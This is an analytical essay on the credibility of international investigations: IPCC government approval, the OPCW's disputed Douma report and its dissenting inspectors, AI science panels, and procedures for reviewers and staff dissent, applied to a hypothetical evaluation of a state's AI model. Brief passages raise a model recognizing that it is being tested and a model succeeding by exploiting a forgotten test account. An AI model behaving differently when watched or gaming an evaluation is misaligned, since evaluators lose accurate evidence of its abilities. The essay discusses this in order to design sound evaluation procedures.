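The council had pointed out that the scientists in charge of preparing a report also chose its review editors, so the review was not truly independent. It contrasted this with the US National Research Council, where a separate committee of about 30 people oversees the review of reports. The IPCC's 2013 rules did not fix this weakness, and the leaders of each working group still chose the editors.

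### Does government approval bind governments or weaken the text?

Governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, usually over a week, but they don't edit the chapters. De Pryck, who has watched these sessions, describes in *Governmental Approval* how delegates object and the scientists on the podium suggest new wording. If a few countries remain unhappy, they meet the scientists in a corridor or side room. The panel can record a disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or governments can agree to delete the disputed sentence.

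Supporters of the procedure say that it commits governments to the science. In 2009 the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN summit that the governments present had approved the latest assessment and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". The argument has some merit. In 2021 Saudi Arabia approved a sentence blaming humans for global warming, and its approval made the sentence more credible because the finding goes against its interest as an oil exporter.

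A government that has approved a text can still distance itself from it, though approval makes it more awkward to deny a finding later. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that this "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all its findings. At that year's UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

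Critics say governments weaken the text of IPCC summaries. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (Stavins 2014) describes a week of negotiation in Berlin over one summary. Stavins, a Harvard economist, had helped write its section on international cooperation. In a follow-up, *Understanding the IPCC* (Resources), Stavins said governments had deleted much of that section because it conflicted with their negotiating positions, not because they doubted the science. Governments also fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income group. Scientists have some power to resist. The philosopher John Broome recalled that a paragraph on climate justice survived after its authors threatened to resign.

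Governments can also have influence without making threats. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined government comments on the 2022 IPCC summary about cutting emissions. IPCC authors were more likely to accept a comment from the government of the country where they worked. Authors employed directly by governments did not show this favouritism, so Crippa and Bayer suspect career incentives, such as research funding and appointments, more than orders. But when they asked 225 IPCC authors to judge comments in an experiment, the government's nationality had no detectable effect on the judgments. Perhaps governments sometimes send better comments on subjects their own scientists know well, which would produce the same pattern without any bias.

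*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) found that the summaries leaned towards the more severe end of the evidence while staying within the accepted scientific ranges. The study used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims, some of them from press coverage. If governments generally toned down the science, the summaries should sound milder than the technical reports. However, scientists and governments both shape the summaries, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of approval. An earlier study, which Carnegie Science described, found that review generally lengthened the text, though it might shrink on very sensitive issues.

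These results fit Stavins's complaint. Governments seem willing to accept alarming statements about the planet, but they fight over passages that single out groups of countries or bear on a negotiation. Line-by-line approval is therefore a poor model for a disputed accusation, because an accusation has to single out somebody. If the OPCW had needed every member's consent to its Douma report, Syria or Russia could have blocked it.

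Governments can also delay a report without changing its text. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) reported in October that the IPCC's members had argued for nearly three years over when to publish its next assessment. Some want all three main volumes published in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's next review of progress, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Others want to spread them over 2028 and 2029, and say that a rushed timetable would politicize the science. On 4 December, Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that governments had agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on publication dates.

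### Russia's objections to the Douma report

An accused state can have a right to reply without any power over the text. Investigators publish the state's objections alongside their own answers, so that readers can compare the two sides as Goldman's layperson would.

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission published its Douma report on 1 March 2019. Syria sent objections ten days later, and Russia sent its own on 26 April. The OPCW doesn't normally debate its investigations in public, as al-bab's *OPCW replies to Russian and Syrian critiques of its Douma report* (2019) noted, but it answered both governments, somewhat belatedly, in a document dated 21 May that quoted their objections in full and replied point by point. Russia said it did not question the competence of the OPCW's experts, and most of its objections were specific enough to check.

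| Russia's objection | The OPCW's answer | How good is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the building with the cylinder on the bed contained the explosive TNT, so a blast made the hole in the roof | Laboratories found TNT in 20 samples, as expected after weeks of heavy fighting | Good. TNT this widespread can't show what made one hole |
| That hole was more than twice as wide as the cylinder | The cylinder measured 140 by 35 cm, had a frame attached and probably landed flat, making a hole of 166 by 105 cm | Good, if the cylinder did land flat |
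| The report put casualties at 70 to 500 but deaths at 43 | The OPCW counts only survivors as casualties | Good |
| Gas from a 3 cm opening in a well-ventilated top-floor room could not have killed people mostly on the first and second floors | The mission had not tried to relate the deaths to the quantity of gas, because it did not know the air circulation or who was where | Honest, but it leaves the question open |
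| The two laboratories' results for chlorinated chemicals matched in only one case across 33 samples | Each laboratory's findings "are considered factual" | Poor. It doesn't explain the difference |

The exchange about drop height shows how a narrow mandate can weaken a reply. Russia calculated that the report's impact speeds of 30 to 60 metres per second corresponded to a fall of 45 to 180 metres. It said that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns, and that a cylinder dropped from there would have hit the roof at about 200 metres per second and done far more damage. The OPCW replied that its mission had made no assumptions about aircraft or altitude because these were outside its mandate.

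That was accurate but left Russia's figure unchallenged. The figure is right for a fall without air:

speed = √(2 × 9.8 × 2,000) ≈ 198 metres per second

Air resistance would make the real speed lower, and much lower for a cylinder falling on its side. Pointing this out would not have assigned blame for the attack. The question still deserved an answer, because a cylinder falling at a lower speed might also have done more damage than the mission observed. The attribution team's later minimum height of about 140 metres is consistent with a much higher flight, but it doesn't show how a cylinder falling from 2,000 metres would have behaved.

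### Did the replies persuade anyone?

The OPCW's answers did not persuade Russia. Nebenzia (2019) sent largely the same objections to the UN in *Letter dated 20 May 2019 from the Permanent Representative*, a day before the date on those answers. The UN circulated the letter to all member states without the answers, so a diplomat in New York could easily have read only Russia's side. According to *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* (Masterson, 2020), Russia called a special UN meeting in January 2020 to challenge the finding.

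Nobody seems to have measured the effect of such replies on uncommitted governments, and OPCW votes give only a hint. When members created the attribution team in 2018, 24 voted against. When they suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, 15 voted against and 34 abstained. But the two votes concerned different questions, and by 2021 the team had blamed Syria for attacks in another town, so the change can't be attributed to a document about Douma. In Morse and Pratt's experiment, a UN rebuttal cancelled the effect of a denial on willingness to punish. This suggests that replies can work, but the participants read the rebuttal immediately after the denial, whereas Syria's objections had circulated for ten weeks before the OPCW answered them.

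The OPCW could have shortened that delay by showing both governments a draft, giving them two weeks to comment, and publishing their objections and its answers with the report. Crippa and Bayer mention the World Trade Organization, which already includes a government's own position in its reviews of that country's trade policies. Seeing a draft would give the accused state time to prepare its denials or pressure witnesses, so investigators would first have to remove anything that could identify a source. They would also need a firm deadline, because Britain's Iraq war inquiry let the people it criticized respond before publication, and this contributed to its long delay.

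Replies also create a record for later investigators. By using a third laboratory, the attribution team answered Russia's point about the mismatch better than the OPCW had in anything it wrote in 2019.

### Scientific panels on AI

Two international bodies now assess the science of AI, and neither has copied the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated members of an advisory panel, who commented on drafts, as did AI companies and civil society groups. The writers had full discretion over the content, so governments could suggest changes but not impose them. The report doesn't publish comments and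 responses as the IPCC does, so outsiders can't trace how a government's comment affected the text. Its secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, so suspicious readers in Beijing or Moscow may doubt its independence.

The United States backed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report but not the one published in February 2026, whose backers included China, Britain and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, told TIME that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign. Without a public explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the American government objected to the content or to international reports of this kind. Under IPCC rules, threatening to refuse would have given it leverage over the wording. Here, the report lost an endorsement, which matters more for its usefulness in Washington than for its scientific quality.

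The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them together in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The founding resolution gives governments no right to approve the text of the panel's yearly summary report, so their main influence is over who sits on the panel.

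*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a third arrangement, in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would organize a process modelled partly on the IPCC's. The paper praises the scientists' power to veto changes that misrepresent the evidence, but warns that seeking consensus may exclude or play down extreme possibilities. That would be a serious fault in AI safety, where an unlikely disaster may matter more than the most likely outcome.

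All these bodies summarize research. If State A disputes a particular test of its model, they could say how that kind of test usually performs, but none was set up to examine the logs of 20 runs.

### Finding reviewers for State A's case

Many of the people best qualified to review an AI evaluation work for the developer, its competitors or a government with a stake in the result. Academics often depend on the same companies for money, computing power or future jobs. Excluding everyone with a connection might leave reviewers who don't understand the test.

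Much of the work doesn't require knowledge of frontier AI. A statistician can check whether 14 successes in 20 runs support the stated interval, and a security engineer at a bank can judge whether the simulated network resembles a real one. The team needs AI specialists mainly to decide whether the instructions were fair and whether the model might have recognized the test. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for examining a model's inner workings don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept, so even unbiased specialists may disagree on these questions.

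For these questions, the evaluators could let both sides reject reviewers. Suppose a science academy in an uncommitted country lists 15 specialists, of whom four favour State A, four favour the evaluators' governments and seven favour neither. A lottery that picks five has about a 15% chance of choosing at least three who favour the same side. If each side first strikes out three of the other's sympathizers, only one from each side remains, and neither can have a majority. This works only if both sides can tell whom to strike, which is easier if the specialists have to declare their employers, funding and recent consulting work. If State A refuses to take part, the academy could strike names on its behalf.

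The reviewers would publish their comments alongside the evaluators' answers, signing with their names or, if they feared retaliation, with numbers. State A would receive the draft two weeks before publication and could add a reply. If it found a real mistake, the evaluators would correct it and credit State A. The evaluators should finish all their runs before sending the draft, because the developer of a hosted model could change it during those two weeks.

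## Disagreement inside the investigating body

Outside reviewers see only what the investigators send them. Staff who took the samples or read the interview notes know more, and sometimes one of them thinks the published conclusion is wrong. If the body doesn't disclose the disagreement and somebody leaks it, the accused government can cite a critic whom it can't easily be accused of inventing. This happened to the OPCW over its investigation of the attack on Douma.

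### Two drafts of the interim report

On the evening of 7 April 2018, videos began to circulate showing bodies in an apartment building in rebel-held Douma. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syria on 14 April, the day the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission entered the country. Three powerful member states therefore had a stake in the result before the inspectors had collected any evidence. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), the inspectors could not visit the first site until 21 April, partly because a security team came under fire there. By then, residents had buried the dead, so the mission never examined a body.

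Brendan Whelan, an organic chemist with more than 16 years at the OPCW, coordinated the scientific work from Damascus and wrote most of the first draft of an interim report. In June 2018 managers prepared a shorter version, which later leaked as the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018). It described "high levels" of chlorinated chemicals at the two sites and said the team had enough evidence to determine that chlorine, or a similar chemical, "was likely released from cylinders".

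On 22 June Whelan protested by email to the director-general's chief of cabinet. al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), which compares the drafts, sets out the objections. Whelan thought the evidence about the cylinders was insufficient and the word "high" was misleading, because most of the chemicals were present only in parts per billion. Whelan also complained that managers had cut the discussion of the victims' symptoms and the damage to the cylinders.

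Managers gave way on the strongest wording. The OPCW's interim report (2018), published on 6 July, said only that laboratories had found "various chlorinated organic chemicals" but no nerve agents, and that the team was still studying the chemicals' significance. It didn't say that the amounts were small. The team leader, Sami Barrek, had removed a sentence about concentrations the day before, saying that most of the team supported him. One inspector warned that readers might now take the chemicals as proof of an attack. Another worried about misuse by either side and called the problem "a political wordsmithing situation, not purely technical".

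The final report of March 2019 moved further towards Whelan's position. It called the cylinders a "possible" source instead of a likely one, avoided describing the levels as high and corrected a chemical term that Whelan had criticized. al-bab argues that these changes show managers listened to their staff. The argument is persuasive about the wording of the drafts, but it doesn't cover the toxicologists Whelan had consulted.

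### The missing toxicologists

In June 2018 Whelan and colleagues travelled to Germany to consult military toxicologists. Whelan says these experts ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. Victims had apparently collapsed in piles near an escape route and foamed heavily at the mouth, and the Germans thought chlorine would not have acted this way or so fast. Maté, a journalist who has long supported the dissenters, writes in *‘Highly Protected’* (2026) that the Germans even raised the possibility of a staged attack. He cites the then head of the OPCW's laboratory.

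Bellingcat, an investigative group that rejects the claims of staging, disputes the toxicology in *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 1*. It cites a 2019 medical article as evidence that fluid can build up in the lungs within 30 to 60 minutes of severe chlorine exposure. Paul Blanc, a specialist in the gas's effects on the lungs, told Bellingcat that rapid onset was to be expected. Bellingcat explains the piles of bodies by saying that Syrians had learned to go upstairs during chlorine attacks because the gas sinks, but in this building it came from the roof. It adds that the German meeting lasted an hour and that the mission consulted toxicologists again that autumn.

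These are good reasons to doubt the Germans' opinion, but not to leave it out. The final report conveyed some of the doubt by saying that it was impossible to link the symptoms precisely to a specific chemical. But it also listed "toxicological" analyses from experts among its grounds for concluding that somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and did not mention that one group of experts had disagreed.

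Leaving out one opinion can greatly change a reader's conclusion. Suppose three independent toxicologists each have a 90% chance of calling the symptoms consistent with chlorine if chlorine caused them, and a 30% chance if it didn't. If two say yes and the third says no, the three opinions multiply the odds of chlorine by only about 1.3 (3 × 3 × 1/7). A reader told only about the two who said yes would multiply the odds by 9.

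Whelan's other objection was that the levels of trichlorophenols, one group of the chlorinated chemicals, were no higher than in the natural environment. Judging this requires background samples from elsewhere in Douma, and Whelan's critics give conflicting accounts of whether the mission took any. Bellingcat says that the mission deliberately gathered control samples, while al-bab found no sign that it had sampled other parts of the town. The pattern within the buildings is more informative. Whelan's own draft reported that the most contaminated wood came from a slat under the cylinder on the bed, as one would expect if that cylinder had leaked. The attribution team's 2023 report relied on a more heavily chlorinated phenol that the June 2018 draft had not listed.

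### Henderson's engineering assessment

Ian Henderson, a South African inspector who had joined the OPCW in 1997, used computer modelling to compare the damage with what a fall would cause, and concluded that someone had more likely placed both cylinders by hand than dropped them. Henderson's assessment is dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report came out. The report relied on three outside experts who had reached the opposite conclusion, and did not mention the assessment.

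The OPCW later explained that the assessment "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's mandate, and that Henderson had agreed to pass it to the new attribution team. This explanation is weak because either conclusion about the cylinders pointed at possible attribution. If they fell from the air, the Syrian government or its ally probably dropped them, and if they did not, rebels probably put them there. The OPCW published evidence in its final report that the damage was consistent with an impact, so the mandate can't explain why only the opposite conclusion was unsuitable for publication.

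The OPCW could have given a better reason by saying that its experts had seen more data and explaining where they thought Henderson had gone wrong. The attribution team did much of this in 2023, almost four years after the assessment leaked.

### The leaks of 2019

In May 2019 a group of academics who disputed the Syrian attacks published an assessment by Henderson, an OPCW inspector, online. The OPCW suspended him two days later and had him escorted from the building. Al-Bab suspects that Russia had already seen the document, because a Russian letter of 26 April made very similar points about the cylinders. The similarity gives some support to that suspicion, but engineers working from the same photographs could have noticed the same things.

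That October, Whelan presented documents to an invited panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". The panel said it was convinced, but WikiLeaks did not release the first document to the public until 23 November. In the meantime, supporters repeated claims that nobody else could check. For example, they claimed that the first draft described "a non chemical-related event", when it listed this as one possibility and said there was too little evidence to decide.

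The OPCW lost some trust because of the concealment. In *The evidence we were never meant to see*, an opinion article in The Independent, the journalist Robert Fisk wrote that readers had assumed the OPCW was telling the whole truth about chlorine attacks, "Until now." Fisk had reported sceptically from Douma the year before, so his article is weak evidence that people with no earlier view lost trust. A request from Brazil may be better evidence. Robinson's *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack* says that Brazil's government asked the OPCW at a Security Council meeting to answer a long review by the dissenters' supporters. Robinson, who helped write the review, says the OPCW had not answered it.

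On 20 January 2020, Henderson spoke by video to an informal meeting of Security Council members that Russia had arranged, because a visa problem had prevented travel to New York. Henderson told them that by July 2018 inspectors who had been to Douma seriously doubted that a chemical attack had occurred, and that a new core team, most of whom had not worked in Douma, then reversed the inspectors' understanding. Henderson also gave the states a written account, according to the Ron Paul Institute's *New leaks shatter OPCW's attacks on Douma whistleblowers*. No OPCW colleague with full access to the later evidence was at the meeting to debate the engineering.

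### The confidentiality inquiry

The OPCW published the results of its inquiry into the leak on 6 February 2020. Its deputy director-general had overseen outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. Henderson declined to take part, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW rejected. The OPCW called them Inspectors A and B in its report, although many people already knew their names.

| | Inspector A (Henderson) | Inspector B (Whelan) |
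|---|---|---|
| Role in the investigation | Not a formal member of the mission, but took measurements and helped process the cylinders | A member who stayed at the Damascus command post because of incomplete training |
| Main finding | Commissioned a university study against instructions and gave its professors secret files | Went on discussing secret material with OPCW staff after leaving in August 2018 |
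| Evidence of leaking to the website | Insufficient | Insufficient |

The OPCW also argued that neither inspector had seen the evidence from the investigation's last seven months, when the mission did most of its analysis. This is a serious objection to their judgement of the final report. The inquiry's other objection, that Whelan had agreed to the interim report in writing, is much weaker because that report contained no conclusion about chlorine.

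The inquiry was meant to establish who had mishandled secret information. But when the director-general, Fernando Arias, presented it to member states, he also said that the inspectors' conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". An inspector who breaks confidentiality rules can still be right about the technical evidence. Arias announced the misconduct and the scientific verdict together, which made it easy for critics to say that the OPCW had punished the two inspectors for disagreeing.

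### What the tribunal decided

Whelan appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. Its ruling, Judgment No. 5122, attracted little attention until 30 April 2026, about six months after the tribunal issued it. The tribunal set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 disciplinary decisions against Whelan. It found that the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied due process before imposing the sanctions, which included a ban on future employment. It awarded 20,000 euros in moral damages and 2,000 in costs, according to Almassian in *Whistleblower Vindicated*. Whelan had initially asked for 350,000.

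The tribunal did not decide whether chlorine killed the people in Douma, whether the cylinders fell from a helicopter or whether managers had manipulated the report. Almassian, who supports Whelan, and Al-Bab, which does not, agree that the ruling did not settle the dispute over the evidence. But Almassian thinks the ruling damages the credibility of the OPCW's handling of the case, while Al-Bab sees it as only a procedural defeat.

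One of the OPCW's complaints to the tribunal was that Whelan's 2019 letters to Arias contained secret information from toxicologists that "was not included in the Final Report". Whelan and Maté call this an admission that the OPCW suppressed critical evidence. The complaint confirms that the OPCW left the information out, but it doesn't show why, or that the toxicologists were right.

The OPCW also submitted an email in which the chief of cabinet told two officials that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan had asked them to help bring the toxicologists' opinion to Arias's attention, and treats the email as proof that management shut out dissenters. The OPCW may instead have wanted to avoid informal contact with a suspect during an inquiry, since it notified Whelan of the suspicion that same day. But Whelan had first written to Arias in March 2019, before anything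 leaked. By Whelan's account, the only reply came in June, answered none of the objections and included a reminder about secrecy, so a former employee with a specific scientific complaint had nowhere to take it.

Awards like Whelan's are weak evidence of who was right. In an earlier case, the same tribunal awarded 15,000 Swiss francs to Francesco Zambon, a former World Health Organization (WHO) official who had complained of retaliation. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*, the award was only for the WHO's failure to distance itself from an official's remarks.

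### The case for publishing dissent

The argument that a body should publish its staff's disagreements has four premises:

1. Most outsiders can't check the evidence, so they rely partly on whether the qualified people who saw it agree.
2. A report that omits a serious disagreement makes those people seem more united than they were.
3. Hidden dissent often comes out anyway, and does more damage as a leak.
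4. The body can publish the dissent with an answer at a lower cost than the expected damage from hiding it.

The first premise follows from Goldman's account of how laypeople choose between experts, and the toxicology example supports the second. The argument applies only to disagreements that bear on the conclusion, since readers don't need to know about trivial ones.

The third depends on how many people know about the assessment. Henderson showed it to at least seven colleagues. If Henderson and those seven each had a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak was already about one in three. If the body would lose three times as much trust from a leak as from publication, publishing becomes the better choice at about that point. The 5% and the factor of three are invented, but the risk of a leak grows every year that the dispute goes on.

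The fourth premise is the most contested, because a hostile state will exploit published dissent. Russia would certainly have quoted a dissenting page in the Douma report. *OPCW Execs Praised Whistleblower & Criticized Syria Cover-up, Leaks Reveal* (Consortium News, 2020), a partisan account of leaked messages, reports that one OPCW official held back from raising the alarm for fear of helping the "Russian narrative". The fear was understandable, but the silence also helped Russia, which could then present both a dissent and a cover-up.

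A stronger version of the objection is that readers may give one dissenter as much weight as nine colleagues. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, everyone saw how many experts were on each side of a question, but people who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts. Publishing a count of who agreed may therefore not be enough. The body also has to explain why the dissenter did not persuade the majority.

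A promise to publish dissent also gives a hostile state more reason to recruit a dissenter, so the rules for publication have to work even when the dissenter is dishonest.

### Can dissent harm inquiry?

Philosophers have debated whether some dissent does more harm than good to science itself. In a 2015 article on climate scepticism, Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that it can. Scientists may spend their time answering poor objections, avoid controversial subjects or soften their conclusions for fear of attack. Biddle and Leuschner proposed that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful when four conditions hold together:

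- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- It tolerates risks to the public in order to avoid risks to producers, such as the cost of regulation.
- Those two kinds of risk fall mainly on different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue, most fully in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), that nobody has found criteria that reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. Scientists disagree about which standards apply and how to weigh the risks. Efforts to silence or discredit harmful dissent may therefore do the same to useful dissent, and may discourage people from speaking up. De Melo-Martín and Intemann think it is more useful to make scientific institutions trustworthy and to admit that many policy disputes are about values.

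Douma does not fit Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions well. Either error risked severe harm, since wrongly rejecting the finding could have let a government go on gassing civilians and wrongly accepting it could have justified bombing an innocent government. The rules Henderson broke concerned secrecy, not engineering. If managers had used the conditions to decide whether to publish, they would have been judging their own critics. Biddle and Leuschner are more convincing about the burden of answering repeated bad objections, which a body can reduce with deadlines and page limits without ruling on anyone's motives.

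### Formal routes for dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has for decades let employees who disagree with an official position on safety file a formal "differing professional opinion". A manager appoints a small panel, including someone from a list the employee suggests. The panel reports to a senior official, who issues a written decision that the employee can appeal. If the employee wishes, the commission can publish the case file after removing sensitive material.

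Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this system in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The commission rejected his opinion. His opinion leaked in August 2014, but within weeks the commission released the file with its reasons, so readers could compare the two sides.

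The system can also be very slow. Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the commission, raised concerns in 1991 about cracks in steam generator tubes. The dispute was still open in February 2000, when a tube failed at the Indian Point plant near New York. An expert advisory committee reported the following year and agreed with some of his concerns.

American intelligence agencies record which of them dissent from a joint estimate. In their October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, most agencies said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which turned out to be right, wrote in the same document that the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case", partly because it disagreed with the others about the purpose of some aluminium tubes.

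The dissent had little effect on the public debate because the document was secret. A public version released that month left out the bureau's alternative view, and the administration declassified that view only in July 2003, four months after the invasion. So a body can record dissent fairly and still mislead outsiders if the version they read omits it.

### Dissent among AI staff

AI developers have begun recording some internal disagreements, as the STREAM standard asks them to. Staff who speak up also have some legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing employees who work on the gravest risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. In the European Union, the general whistleblower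 directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These laws are much more useful to someone who thinks a company is hiding a danger than to an evaluator who thinks a report exaggerates one, because exaggeration is usually neither a catastrophic risk nor a crime. In a dispute with State A, that evaluator's dissent would matter most.

The best-known AI dissenters of 2026 objected mainly to their companies' conduct. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

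A resignation like Robinson's gives readers some reason to examine OpenAI's safety reports more closely, but it doesn't show which result to doubt. A government that disliked one result could still cite the resignation to discredit all of them. AI companies could make that harder by publishing, with each report, any specific objections from the people who worked on it. If worried staff leave, as Yoshua Bengio urged them to do in October, fewer people will be able to raise such objections.

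### A dissent procedure for State A's case

The evaluators who tested State A's model could adopt these rules before the first run:

1. The team deposits a list of everyone who will see the full logs. When the draft is ready, each of them states whether they agree with the record (14 successes in 20 runs) and with the claim about the model's ability.
2. Anyone on the list may file a dissent of up to two pages within ten days. It must identify the claim it disputes and the evidence that would settle the matter.
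3. A panel of three checks it within two weeks. The dissenter picks one member, the team leader another and a science academy in an uncommitted country the third. The panel may remove secrets but can't block a dissent for being wrong.
4. The team publishes the dissent, the panel's findings and its own answer with the report, and puts a sentence about them in the public summary. The dissenter may sign with a number instead of a name.
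5. People who leave keep the right to file for two years, and nobody may treat a filing as a breach of confidentiality.
6. Different people investigate any alleged misconduct, and they don't comment on whether the dissent is correct.

The procedure has to handle both sincere and planted dissenters. In the table below, the sincere dissenter is an engineer who has found a real fault, and the planted one is an evaluator whom State A has secretly paid.

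| | Sincere dissenter | Planted dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A forgotten test account gave the model a way in | The team deleted five failed runs |
| What the panel finds | The model used the account in 3 of its 14 successes | The deposited plan, linked logs and observers' notes account for exactly 20 runs |
| What the team publishes | The dissent and a corrected score | The dissent and the evidence against it |
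| What State A can do | Attack an error that the team has already corrected | Quote the accusation without the answer |

If the team counts the three tainted successes as failures, the score falls from 14 to 11 out of 20, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%. The team can still claim that the model is able to complete the intrusion, but its estimate of how often the model succeeds is lower. Without the procedure, the engineer might have taken the logs to a journalist, and State A could have called all 14 successes fraudulent.

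A cleverer plant would avoid claims that the panel could refute with the logs, and might instead object that the simulated network does not resemble a real company's. The panel couldn't disprove this, because it is partly true, but the damage would be small if the report had already stated that limit. A plant could also point out a real fault, which the team should correct just as it would for the engineer, so the panel doesn't need to know who is sincere.

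State A would still announce that the evaluators disagreed, but this would sound less alarming if readers were used to seeing dissents. If each member of a ten-person team independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a correct finding, about 40% of correct findings would come with at least one dissent. The team should therefore publish dissents in routine cases too, long before a government has a reason to look for one.

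The procedure can't stop a planted team member from stealing the logs or the names of colleagues. Preventing that is the job of the team's security staff. The procedure also can't protect a team member whose family lives in State A from pressure to file a dissent. The academy's panel member could interview such a person privately, but might not learn the truth.

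## Independence from governments with a stake in the result

Custody records, outside review and dissent procedures offer little reassurance if one government controls the investigating body, since a captured body can adopt all of them. Nearly every inspectorate and evaluator calls itself independent, so a foreign ministry learns very little from that claim alone. The ministry can learn more by finding out who can dismiss the body's director, who supplies its money, staff and equipment, and who supplies its evidence. Public records often contain the answers, even when the investigation is secret.

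### Who can remove the head

In 2000 the OPCW's members unanimously gave their first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a second term, to run until 2005. In early 2002 the United States began trying to remove him, alleging mismanagement. In a speech published by the Acronym Institute (2002), one speaker who wanted him removed complained of an "abdication of transparency, of responsibility, and of judgement". Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Joining would have let in OPCW inspectors and might have weakened the case for an invasion. The timing makes his explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

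John Bolton, a senior State Department official, went to The Hague to ask for Bustani's resignation. Bustani would not resign. According to a former OPCW official who spoke to the Associated Press, Bolton then left the meeting, warning that the United States would use another method.

In March the OPCW's Executive Council voted 17 to 5, with 18 abstentions, for the American motion of no confidence in Bustani. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all 41 council members, or 28 votes. The United States then asked for a special conference of all member states, which removed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Stanič (2004), in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*, explains that the conference needed only two-thirds of the states present and voting. Abstentions did not count, so 48 votes out of 55 were easily enough,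 although they came from only a third of the OPCW's 145 members. If 18 of the abstainers had voted against the motion, it would have failed.

Many European countries and India supported the motion, while Brazil, China, Russia, Iran, Mexico, Cuba and Belarus opposed it, according to Brugger (2002). The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and its diplomats had warned that it would pay nothing more, including the second half of that year's contribution. Some governments may therefore have supported the motion to save the organization, so the vote is weak evidence that Bustani had managed it badly.

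Bustani appealed to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which later heard Brendan Whelan's case. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside his dismissal and awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and 50,000 euros in moral damages (*Judgment No. 2232*). The judges found that the conference had acted at "the insistent request of the United States" and that its stated reason, a lack of confidence, was extremely vague. They held that member states could not end the appointment whenever they liked, because that would expose officials to political pressure. States could remove a head early for grave misconduct, but only after a hearing before an impartial body. The judges did not decide whether Bustani had been a good manager. He did not return to the post, because a year earlier members had chosen Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina to replace him (Gordon, 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*).

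*Casenote*, a legal commentary, criticizes the ruling, pointing out that the head of an international organization holds a political office as well as being an employee, and that member states need some way to replace a bad head. The tribunal's hearing requirement allows for that, though it would make removal slower.

A government can also get rid of the head of an international body without breaking a contract. Robert Watson, the IPCC's chairman, had called for urgent action on climate change. Three days before the vote on Bustani, he lost an election for a second term to Rajendra Pachauri, whom the United States supported. Watson's term had expired, so he had nothing to appeal against. Long before the vote, a head who hopes for another term has reason to avoid offending powerful members.

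### Spies among the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended heavily on governments, which lent it equipment and inspectors and usually kept paying the inspectors' salaries. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents, UNSCOM also sought help from intelligence agencies, including Israel's. From 1996 some of its inspectors carried equipment to record the radio traffic of Iraqi units they suspected of moving the hidden material.

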